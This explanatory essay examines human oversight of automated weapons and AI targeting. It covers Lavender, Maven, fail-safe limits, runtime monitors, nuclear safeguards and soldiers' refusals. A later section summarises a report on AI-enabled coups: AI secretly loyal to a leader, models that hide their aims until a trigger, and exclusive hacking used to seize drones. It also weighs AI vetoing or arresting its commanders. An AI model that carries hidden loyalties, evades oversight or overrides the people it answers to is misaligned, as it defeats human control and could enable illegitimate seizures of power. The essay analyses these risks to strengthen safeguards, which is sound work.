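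The outcome depended on which partner was stronger. In one study, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy and people with 55 percent. Together they reached 69 percent, which was worse than the AI alone. With photographs of birds, the AI was again 73 percent accurate, but people reached 81 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, human reviewers become less useful as the machine becomes better than they are at the task.

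Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people working with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the job, but the researchers caution that the division of work may not be the cause. They checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, so the data may contain mistakes.

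The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) raises this possibility and examines whether telling people the outcomes of their decisions helps. Military reviewers may have the same problem, because they often never find out who was in the building they approved as a target.

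These averages are evidence against using a reviewer to raise accuracy. But by the formula for when a check is worthwhile, a reviewer who lowers accuracy can still be justified if the errors they catch would do far more harm than their needless refusals.

### How long does it take to take over?

A person on the loop also has to stay alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong, and then act quickly. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly in cars that ask the driver to take over. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to do so. A car at 70 miles per hour covers about 85 metres in that time.

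Some drivers need much longer. In 2017, Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles per hour, with no emergency to hurry them. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, and a car at that speed travels about 800 metres in the longest of those times. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that even after taking over, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds before they were steering steadily again.

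All these drivers received a request to take over. An operator who has to notice the problem without one may need longer, and a request can come too late to help, as in Tempe, where the Uber car sounded its alert about a fifth of a second before the crash. We can't infer a weapons operator's takeover time from these cases, because the operator has different things to look at and different controls. But they show that someone can be sitting at the controls and still be far from ready to use them.

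In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when they have to step in. She called this an irony of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues apply it to today's AI. People who have to approve a long series of requests can also develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding pauses that make them think. These recommendations draw mostly on research into civilian work, such as programming, so they may not be enough in a war.

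Tiredness can distort people's sense of how well they are doing. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an experiment in which people tried to detect undersea threats. Automatic cues didn't help alert participants find more threats. Tired participants didn't detect fewer threats with the cues, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A commander who relies on how sure a tired operator sounds could be misled.

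### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known wartime dispute over human review concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, often just to confirm that the target was male, although the army knew that the software was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

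The army acknowledged that Lavender existed but, as The Cove recounts, described it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It rejected the report's figures as baseless and said its systems were meant to help human analysts, not replace them.

Kahn and colleagues cite a later Washington Post investigation and believe that the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target its commanders required. Outsiders can't settle this without the army's records.

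If Abraham's sources were right, the review could hardly have caught the most likely errors, because a policeman or a militant's brother whom the software had mistaken for a fighter would also be male. The reviewers also didn't have to work so quickly to get through all the names. At ten minutes per name, 30 reviewers working eight-hour shifts could check 37,000 names in 26 days.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important decision came before the review, when a commander chose an acceptable error rate. Accepting a 10 percent chance of error means, in effect, accepting about 3,700 mistakes in a list of 37,000. A reviewer who faithfully applies that standard will let most of those mistakes through, however long they spend on each name.

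### Maven and the school in Minab

Maven is an American decision-support system, built largely by the software company Palantir, that helps officers find and choose targets. Before the 2026 war with Iran, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. According to Kahn and colleagues, the earlier cell had needed more than 2,000 support staff. They also cite reports that in the Iran war Maven gave senior commanders information within minutes, when it had once taken hours or days.

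*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven had helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Each target may have received more than 86 seconds of review, because many people may have worked in parallel and planners may have approved some of the targets before the war began.

The number of people matters as much as the pace. If 2,000 people split 1,000 targets among them and each work an eight-hour shift, every target gets an average of 16 hours of human attention. With 20 people, the average falls to less than ten minutes. These staff numbers are hypothetical, because the number of people who reviewed the Iranian targets isn't public. Software can do much of the work that once took a large staff, but a smaller staff has fewer people who might notice that something looks wrong.

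One of the strikes hit the school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

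Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision. He also said he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

It is therefore not publicly known whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether Claude contributed, or what the person who approved the strike had seen. The officials and Palantir could both be right, because software can work as designed and still give a bad result from old data. In that case, the person who approved the target could have caught the error only by looking at something more recent than the system's data. If someone did give a warning that others ignored, then a human noticed the danger but lacked the authority to stop the strike or couldn't reach anyone who had it.

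### Who gets the blame?

After a failure, investigators often find that a person approved the machine's action or could have stopped it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a nominal supervisor can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system's reputation and the organisation behind it.

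The reviewer with 29 seconds per target shows how this can happen. If the software is wrong 1 percent of the time, the reviewer sees about ten wrong targets a day and, with so little time, approves most of them. Each approval carries the reviewer's name, but the manager who decided that one reviewer was enough and the engineer who left the age of the data off the screen may not appear in the records.

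Blaming the person nearest the controls is sometimes fair. The Tempe operator had been looking at her phone, and Arizona prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment. But the prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had relied on her as the only check on its software.

An organisation can benefit from a nominal reviewer even before anything goes wrong. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares careless claims about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. It notes that some European data-protection rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. A company may therefore be able to avoid some obligations by adding a person to the process, even if that person changes nothing. The paper also quotes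 the researcher Ben Green, who argues that requirements for human oversight let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm.

In other cases it may be hard to blame anyone. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, Simpson discusses a famous move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in 2016 against Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go. Expert commentators found the move baffling, and the program estimated that a human would have had a one-in-10,000 chance of playing it. The move turned out to be decisive, and AlphaGo won the game.

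A commander who gets equally strange advice from an AI can't easily tell whether it is brilliant or mistaken. If she rejects it, she can defend her decision by the ordinary standards of military judgement, but she may give up a decisive advantage. If she accepts it and people die, it may be unfair to blame her for trusting a system with an excellent record, and its designers may have done nothing wrong either. Simpson concludes that keeping a human in the loop doesn't guarantee that anyone will deserve the blame.

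### The case against human override

Some critics think that asking a person to approve each attack makes mistakes more likely. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argued in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that human override is least reliable when the stakes are highest, because people are then rushed, frightened and short of information.

Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after hearing that one may be carrying explosives. They could look at how it moves and whether it behaves oddly for the area. Santoro argues that if such clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model. If they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for killing someone. And if the situation is too unusual for a model trained on a lot of data, he doubts that a single frightened person will do better.

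He would therefore have people make the main decision in advance, by choosing how many missed threats they will accept to avoid killing civilians. Once the system was in use, operators would watch for general problems instead of judging each target.

Santoro is right that someone has to choose between those two kinds of error, and that a frightened soldier shouldn't make the choice alone. His argument is weaker when the person has information that the system lacks. A soldier might recognise the driver, or hear over the radio that a wedding is taking place nearby. But Santoro is criticising the use of an operator who has "no more information than the system itself possesses". Supporters of human checks largely agree with him about that case, because such an operator has no independent evidence.

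A person can also recognise that a situation is unfamiliar without knowing the right answer. That is often enough when refusing carries little risk. If the van is driving away from the soldiers, they can usually let it go. But if it is speeding towards their checkpoint, hesitating may kill them, and Santoro's case is much stronger.

Davidovic (2022) argues in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* that the demand for a human is sometimes misplaced. People usually want a human in the loop for safety, but if tests show that a weapon makes fewer mistakes without one, safety becomes a reason to leave the human out. She also sees no moral difference between an officer who picks one target and one who marks out an area and describes the targets to attack inside it, as long as the information is equally good.

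That condition is hard to meet. An officer who picks one target can use what is known at that moment, while an officer who marks out an area has to predict who will be there later. The difference may be small for warships on the open sea over the next ten minutes, but it could be large for a town over the next day.

Davidovic's most troubling point is that engineers can train operators to agree with the software while testing a weapon. If operators keep rejecting a correct target because something next to it looks like a school bus, the engineers might remove the misleading object from the display. The operators then agree with the software more often, and the test scores improve. Each such change may be sensible, but together they may lead operators to approve a target even when the object next to it really is a school bus.

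An army could plant errors to test whether its reviewers are really checking the machine. Some airport X-ray systems already insert fake weapons into images of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. An army could mix false targets into its software's proposals and remove any approved ones before a weapon could act on them. By the 3/n rule, a reviewer who caught all of 30 planted errors would probably miss no more than about 10 percent of similar ones. The army could also count how many good targets the same reviewer rejected. But the planted errors would have to resemble the software's real mistakes, and the army may not know what those look like until the software has made some.

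## Which checks still work when no person is fast enough?

When people can't react in time, they can still decide beforehand where a machine may act, for how long, against what and with how much force, and build those authority limits into it. The limits hold no matter how badly the machine judges its targets. People can also have a second, simpler machine check the first, or divide the power to act so that no single agent has all of it.

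### Six kinds of limit

Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, can find vehicles with its own radar. The crew can mark out an area before launch, so that the missile searches only there and destroys itself if it finds nothing. This limit protects a farmer's tractor in the next valley, but not a friendly tank that has driven into the marked area.

Some American landmines, scattered by aircraft or artillery, blow themselves up after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, depending on the type and setting. This time limit should protect a child who walks across the field a year later, unless the self-destruct mechanism failed, but it doesn't protect one who crosses in the first hour.

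A weapon can be limited to certain types of target. The Israeli Harpy drone circles over an area and dives only at radars that are transmitting. It won't attack a bus or a house, but it can't detect a school next to the radar. The Department of Defense applies a broader limit, exempting supervised weapons that defend bases and ships from its special senior review only if they select equipment, rather than people, as targets.

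The US Navy's CAPTOR, a Cold War sea mine, could attack only once because it held a single torpedo, which it released when it detected a submarine. This limited mistaken attacks to one per mine, so a field of 100 mines could still make 100 of them.

Limits on force keep each mistake small enough to correct. Boeing's redesigned MCAS, for example, can't push an aircraft's nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. An air-defence system might be allowed to jam a suspicious drone's radio but not to shoot at it. If it jammed a harmless drone by mistake, the owner would usually lose only the drone, though a jammed drone can still fall on somebody.

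The last kind of limit applies when a machine loses contact with its operators. An American Reaper drone is supposed to fly a pre-set route until the link returns. In September 2009, one stopped responding over Afghanistan and headed for the border, and the US Air Force sent a fighter to shoot it down. Even when such a limit works, an enemy can send the drone home by jamming its radio.

### What limits can do for a base

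Suppose a missile battery defending a base has 60 interceptors, uses one per target and never misses. One day its software fails and identifies every aircraft as hostile, and nobody manages to turn the battery off.

The battery has a range of 10 kilometres. About 20 friendly or civilian aircraft come within range each hour, or 480 a day. The battery shoots down the first 60 in about three hours and stops only because it has run out of interceptors.

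Suppose the commander had set three limits. The battery can fire only at aircraft within 2 kilometres, switches itself off after 30 minutes, and can fire only four times before someone has to reset it. If aircraft cross the region in straight lines at random, the number that enter a circle is proportional to its width. A circle one-fifth as wide therefore gets four aircraft an hour, or two in half an hour.

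| Limits in force | Aircraft within reach, on average | Aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|
| None (10 km, on all day) | 480 | 60 |
| Area only (2 km, on all day) | 96 | 60 |
| Area and time (2 km, 30 minutes) | 2 | 2 on average |
| Area, time and shots (2 km, 30 minutes, 4 shots) | 2 | 2 on average, never more than 4 |

The area limit alone saves nobody in this example, although it would give people far more time to cut the power, because the battery would take 15 hours instead of three to use up its interceptors. Adding the half-hour time limit lowers the average loss to two aircraft, but if 15 friendly helicopters landed at the base during that half hour, the battery could still shoot down all of them. Only the shot limit guarantees that no more than four are lost.

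The limits weaken the defence. If ten hostile drones attack together, the battery stops after destroying four, and the other six get through unless someone resets it in time. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 40 seconds to cover the last 2 kilometres, which may be long enough for a reset, but a missile at twice the speed of sound takes only three. The commander might therefore choose a wider circle when expecting missiles, and clear friendly aircraft out of it first.

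Each limit also covers only one battery, so 25 batteries with the same fault could together shoot down 100 aircraft without any battery exceeding its limit of four.

### A simple monitor for a complex machine

Fixed limits are crude, because the same action can be safe at one moment and fatal at the next. Runtime assurance sets limits that depend on the situation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers let a complex controller run the machine but add a monitor. When the machine gets close to a safety boundary, the monitor hands control to a simple backup controller or changes the command just enough to keep the machine safe.

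The monitor can't wait until something has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller could prevent the crash. A state counts as safe only if the backup could still avoid an accident from there. For a car with braking b at a distance d from a wall, the earlier stopping-distance formula, without the reaction time, limits the speed v as follows:

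v² ≤ 2·b·d

If a vehicle can brake at 7 metres per second squared and a wall is 50 metres ahead, its highest safe speed is about 26 metres per second (59 miles per hour). The monitor leaves the complex controller in charge below that speed and brakes when the vehicle reaches it. A real monitor would brake slightly earlier, to allow for its own reaction time and measurement errors.

The formula doesn't depend on who or what is driving, so the monitor works the same way whether the controller is a person or a neural network that nobody understands. Engineers can therefore verify the monitor thoroughly and leave it unchanged when they update the complex software. This helps with one problem in testing driverless cars, which is that each new version starts without a record of its own. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a monitor adds to the evidence that a controller is safe but doesn't replace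 it.

*Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777. A complex controller flies the aircraft efficiently in a wide range of conditions, while a second controller, based on the older and simpler one in the Boeing 747, keeps it within the limits of the earlier design.

Runtime assurance works best when the boundary is something a sensor can measure, such as height or distance. Like formal proof, it can help keep an armed drone inside a permitted area, but it can't stop the drone from misidentifying civilians there as soldiers.

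### The fighter that pulls up by itself

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, twice ordered him by radio to recover. As the instructor shouted for the third time, the F-16 rolled upright and pulled out of the dive by itself, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had recognized the problem and decided what to do within seconds, but he could not move the other aircraft's controls.

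The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to pull up now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is clear.

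Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system therefore stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, when pulling up suddenly could cause an accident. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or switch the system off.

To find out what pilots would consider interference, researchers in 1995 had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then. One pilot told researchers that a single false alarm would probably make pilots turn the system off, so even a very low rate of wrong vetoes (f in the earlier formula) could have reduced the share of errors caught (c) to zero.

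The system entered service in 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel is about to install it, and that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division credited it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. It attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to pilots flying into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of those crashes. The US Navy is also about to install the system, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

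Counting saves requires judging what would have happened otherwise, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious but harder in other cases. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* examined three incidents involving the F-22, which has a simpler version of the system with a minimum altitude that the pilot sets. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counted only one. In one of the disputed cases, the software only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself. Lockheed Martin gave the lower figure even though it helped to develop the system and has a reason to promote it.

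Auto GCAS and MCAS both move an aircraft's nose without a command from the pilot, but with very different results. Auto GCAS makes one familiar manoeuvre for a few seconds, when a crash is otherwise almost certain, and pilots train with it. MCAS could activate repeatedly because of one faulty sensor, and most MAX pilots had never heard of it.

Machines can also take over for longer when a pilot can't fly. In December 2025, a small aircraft lost cabin pressure near Denver and air traffic controllers couldn't reach its two pilots. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* describes how a Garmin system took control, radioed the control tower and landed the aircraft. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned, so this first emergency use doesn't show how it would have performed without them.

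### Computers that vote

A monitor or backup can also be wrong. Voting redundancy guards against this by using several channels, each with its own computer or sensor, that work out the answer separately. The machine then follows the majority.

Suppose each of three channels gives a wrong answer once in 100 times, independently of the others. At least two will be wrong at once about three times in 10,000, so a majority vote reduces the error rate by a factor of more than 30. But if a shared fault also makes all three wrong once in 1,000 times, the error rate rises to about 13 in 10,000. Most errors then come from the shared fault, and adding more copies of the same channel won't remove it.

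Engineers therefore try to make the channels different from one another. The space shuttle had four computers that ran identical software and voted on each command. A fifth ran software written by a different company, in case the same fault affected the other four. Each of the Boeing 777's three main flight computers contains three processors of different makes.

Programmers who work separately can make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities separately write a program for the same imaginary missile-defence task. They ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than would be expected by chance, probably because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

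*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that software components that learn from data also often share faults, and recommends combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor. For example, the same patch of glare might fool two neural networks trained on the same photographs, but is unlikely to fool both a camera and a radar.

### Two people and a code

Armed forces have long divided authority over nuclear weapons among people as well as machines. The best-known arrangement is the two-person rule. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* explains that at least two screened people must be present whenever anyone has access to an American nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised.

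Coded locks take this further by withholding a code that the people at the weapon need. A permissive action link keeps a weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. Crews of land-based missiles and submarines also need a code from outside before they can launch. In F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, an officer compares entering the code for a land-based missile to cocking a pistol, since the crew still has to pull the trigger.

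These checks catch a careless or disloyal crew member, but not a bad order. Both crew members receive the same message and are supposed to obey it if it is valid. The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons, so the rule divides only the power to carry out an order.

Two people can't confer over each shot from a gun that has to fire within seconds, but they can divide authority over the decision to switch it to automatic, which is usually made much earlier. Modern American warheads combine slow human authority with a fast machine in this way. Each has two "strong links", switches that isolate the parts needed for an explosion. One unlocks only after a person enters a particular signal, which must not be stored in the weapon. The other unlocks only when sensors detect the motion of a real flight to the target. A computer fault is unlikely to produce the human signal, and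 a person on the ground would have difficulty imitating the flight.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders it and never go off otherwise. Nuclear engineers call this the "Always/Never" problem. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver, an engineer at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, explains that anything added to prevent an accidental explosion might also break and prevent a deliberate one. When Sandia's engineers proposed an extra safety switch for missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that it would make the warheads less reliable.

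Some more invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose a safety switch makes each kind of mistake once in 100 times, either opening when it shouldn't or staying shut when it should open. If switches fail independently, then:

| Arrangement | Weapon enabled by mistake | Weapon fails when ordered |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Three switches, all of which must open | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 100 |
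| Three switches, any two of which must open | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

Requiring all three makes an accident 10,000 times less likely but triples the chance of a dud. Requiring any two reduces both kinds of failure, so extra hardware can ease the always/never problem, but an accident is then about 300 times as likely as when all three must open. Requiring all three is clearly better for a hydrogen bomb, because an accident could destroy a city and other bombs can make up for a dud. A majority vote makes more sense for an airliner's controls, where either kind of failure can kill everyone on board. A missile-defence gun is somewhere in between.

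Several safeguards can still fail in the same accident. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb came down by parachute, and the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a low-voltage switch set to "safe", prevented an explosion. A Sandia engineer later pointed out that short circuits and human error had sometimes moved such switches to the wrong position on other flights.

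The American standard now allows no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in any accident. By the 3/n rule, proving this from accidents alone would take three million accidents without an explosion. Engineers instead rely on physical features whose behaviour they can study separately. For example, each warhead has a "weak link", a part it needs in order to explode. In a fire, this part is designed to fail before the safeguards, called "strong links", so the bomb should already be disabled if they fail too.

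The "always" side is easier to measure, because crews can practise. Nautilus Institute's *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes how the US military estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. No exercise can measure "never" in the same way. An organisation that relies on such measurements may therefore notice when a safety device reduces reliability, but not when removing the device makes an accident more likely.

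### How these checks fail

A monitor that depends on the same parts as the machine it watches can fail just when it is needed. In May 2023, an F-16 took off into thick cloud in South Korea and lost some electrical power 11 seconds later. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Electrical Issue, Poor Weather Led to Fiery F-16 Crash in S. Korea* (2024), the navigation system failed within half a minute, and so did Auto GCAS, the automatic ground-avoidance system that might have prevented the crash. The pilot couldn't tell which way was up. He ejected at 710 feet and survived.

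Keeping Auto GCAS running on bad data might have been worse. Its requirements forbid it to act when a system it depends on has failed, because it could then roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. A more independent check would need its own power supply and sensors, which add weight and cost and can also fail.

Limits can also be too wide to prevent accidents. The Patriot system's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a British Tornado matched them. People usually push to widen limits because they notice each time a limit gets in their way but rarely notice the accidents it prevents.

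People may even keep a lock but make it useless by sharing the code with those it is meant to stop. Bruce Blair (2015), a researcher at Princeton University, maintained that until 1977 the code for unlocking America's Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, and that the launch crews knew it. The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever been used to enable or launch the missiles.

A limit that people can change from a distance is only as secure as the connection they use to change it. MilitarySpot's *ICBM Launch Codes Changed Remotely* (2024) reported that the Air Force had for the first time changed codes remotely across its whole land-based missile force. Remote changes let the Air Force quickly replace codes that may have leaked. There is no evidence that the connection is insecure, but an intruder who gained control of one like it could tamper with every lock at once instead of visiting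 each silo.

If the limits on a fleet of drones or taxis are settings in software, an attacker may be able to change them. Physical limits are harder to tamper with. An attacker who takes over a gun's computer may be able to erase a four-shot limit, but can't put a fifth round into a magazine that holds four. The disadvantage is that the gun's crew can't add a fifth round in an emergency either.

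Many of these checks work by stopping the machine, which isn't always safe. For an aeroplane, Hobbs and colleagues suggest a backup controller that flies in a circle known to be clear of obstacles. The backup also has to leave the aircraft with another safe move. For example, turning away from a mountain doesn't help if it leads into a valley too narrow to turn around in.

A ship's gun that malfunctions as a missile approaches has no safe fallback, because shutting it down and letting it fire can both get people killed. The designers have to decide beforehand which risk to take, and the right choice may differ between a crowded strait and the open ocean. They can let the captain choose a setting before the ship enters dangerous waters, while there is still time to think about what else might be flying nearby.

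## Who checks the people and companies that command the machines?

A captain who chooses a gun's settings holds some of the gun's power. Even if engineers solved every problem described so far and built weapons that never misjudged a target and always followed orders exactly, their commander could use all of the weapons' power without persuading anyone to help. If nobody could stop the commander, the commander would be an unchecked agent.

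### Soldiers who refuse

Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. At 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. He sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to demand that he lift it. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, describes several officers who got in the way:

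- Colonel Kim Moon-sang controlled access to the airspace over Seoul. He refused three times to let the special forces' helicopters through, because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. This delayed them by 40 minutes.
- Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring lawmakers out of the building. He told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge.
- All seven members of a military intelligence command's legal office objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers.

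Enough lawmakers reached the building to vote against martial law at about 1 a.m. The soldiers who got inside broke windows and furniture but didn't fire at anyone. Asia News Network's *Who do the soldiers stand for?* argues that Yoon would probably have succeeded if the helicopters had arrived 40 minutes earlier, the soldiers at the bridge had crossed it, and the special forces had quickly obeyed an order to drag the lawmakers out. That is plausible, though crowds outside also slowed the troops.

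The commanders' record is more mixed. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, said days later that he had received an order to drag out the lawmakers and hadn't passed it on, according to OPB's *South Korea's president faces an impeachment vote* (2024). A court later found that Yoon had given him such an order, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Court rejects Yoon’s martial law claim* (2026). But Kwak's troops had gone to the Assembly. In September 2026, a Seoul court sentenced him to nine years in prison and four other commanders to between 10 and 18 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

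Conscience may not have been the only reason for the delays. Semafor's *South Korea’s military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) suggests that soldiers may have moved slowly because they knew that people who joined earlier coups had been prosecuted. The threat of prison would not deter a machine.

Leaders can also replace people who refuse orders. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese army court-martialled and imprisoned him, and other officers led the soldiers who killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

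Refusal is a stronger check when an operation depends on many people. Suppose an unlawful operation fails if any one of 100 officers refuses, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 obey is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. Real officers influence one another, so the true chance would be higher. But if 100 copies of a program with the same 5 percent chance of refusing replace the officers, the copies will probably all make the same choice, and the chance that they all obey rises to about 95 percent.

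### Coups without soldiers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check altogether. Their report, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), describes three dangers.

One risk is that machines might be loyal to a single leader. For example, a country facing war might hurry to replace its soldiers with robots, and the head of state, as formal commander of the armed forces, might insist that the robots obey him. If engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first when the two conflict, the robots may carry out an illegal order, even though no one set out to build an army for a coup.

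Machines might also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company could order its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Some of them might eventually design or control weapons. An army's tests before buying the weapons could come years too late, because the tampering happened inside the company. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until a particular signal appears. In 2025, Davidson and his co-authors considered such deception basic and easy to detect, but they expect detection to become harder.

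The remaining danger is that a few executives or officials could have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking. They might then take over an army's drones without having built them. They wouldn't need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Companies already have their newest models to themselves for a while. Anthropic, for example, had its Mythos model before anyone outside the company could use it, then released it for defensive cybersecurity work in April 2026. Such early access is far from enough to seize a country, and holding back a hacking tool also keeps it from criminals.

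The argument depends on AI surpassing the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. The dangers of AI that is loyal to one leader or has hidden loyalties also depend on governments or armies using such AI widely. The argument doesn't require that only one company leads the field, that the country is a dictatorship, or that engineers have failed to make AI do what they want. If engineers succeed, the danger may be even greater, because the AI will reliably do what the plotters want.

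Forethought proposes several remedies:

- Developers should train AI to follow the law, and to refuse to help with coups or with hiding loyalties in other AI.
- Independent auditors should search for hidden loyalties, with access to a model's internal workings and training data.
- Armies should buy from several suppliers, and no single person should command enough machines to stage a coup.
- Companies should share their strongest capabilities with auditors and with more than one branch of government.

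A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup may be powerful enough to cancel these safeguards first. The authors accept this but think that many plotters would never try unless an opportunity arose. They also argue that some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract, need another party's consent to change. Sharing capabilities is also risky, since every extra organisation with access to a powerful hacking tool could leak it.

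A deeper objection is that human soldiers are an unreliable check. The report itself counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all carried out by people. An army of machines that actually put the law first might be less likely to join a coup than one led by ambitious colonels.

The scenarios are also speculative. Nobody has built robots that can replace an infantry battalion, and holding a country also takes people to run the power stations and collect the taxes, who can go on strike. One reply is that AI could eventually do that work too. That would make the danger more serious, but much more would have to change first.

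### Should a machine refuse an unlawful order?

If refusal is a useful check, engineers could try to build it into the machines. The best-known proposal is *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues. They worry about "AI henchmen" that would break any law on their boss's orders, so they argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse seriously illegal actions, particularly when the agents work for a government. American soldiers already have a similar duty. They must presume that an order is lawful, but must disobey one that is plainly criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners.

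The main objection is that such a machine would have a veto over its commanders. Its training would determine how it applied the law, so whoever trained it would hold much of that veto. A company could train the machine to interpret the law according to the company's own politics, and an enemy could try to trick a weapon into classifying a lawful order as a crime. If a missile-defence gun wrongly refused to fire, its crew could die.

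The law is also often unclear when it matters. Yoon maintained that he had the authority to declare martial law, and the courts took months to settle the question, but a robot outside the National Assembly would have had to respond within minutes. Forethought adds that leaders could use AI to write clever legal justifications for whatever they want the machines to do.

Still, Colonel Kim delayed the helicopters after he asked what the flight was for and didn't get a clear answer. He didn't need to settle a constitutional question first. Engineers could build a similar check into a machine. If it received an order to enter a parliament by force, it could request approval from a second officer and a military lawyer outside the usual chain of command, and send a record of the order to an inspector. The machine could delay the order, but people would make the final decision. This would be a poor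 rule for a gun with a few seconds to stop a missile, but an order for troops to enter their own parliament is rarely that urgent.

The case for building refusal into machines is much stronger than the case for letting them enforce the law against their commanders. A machine that arrested its commanders would be using power of its own, based on a judgement that nobody had checked. If a machine only refuses, however, its commanders are still free to find people who will do the job.

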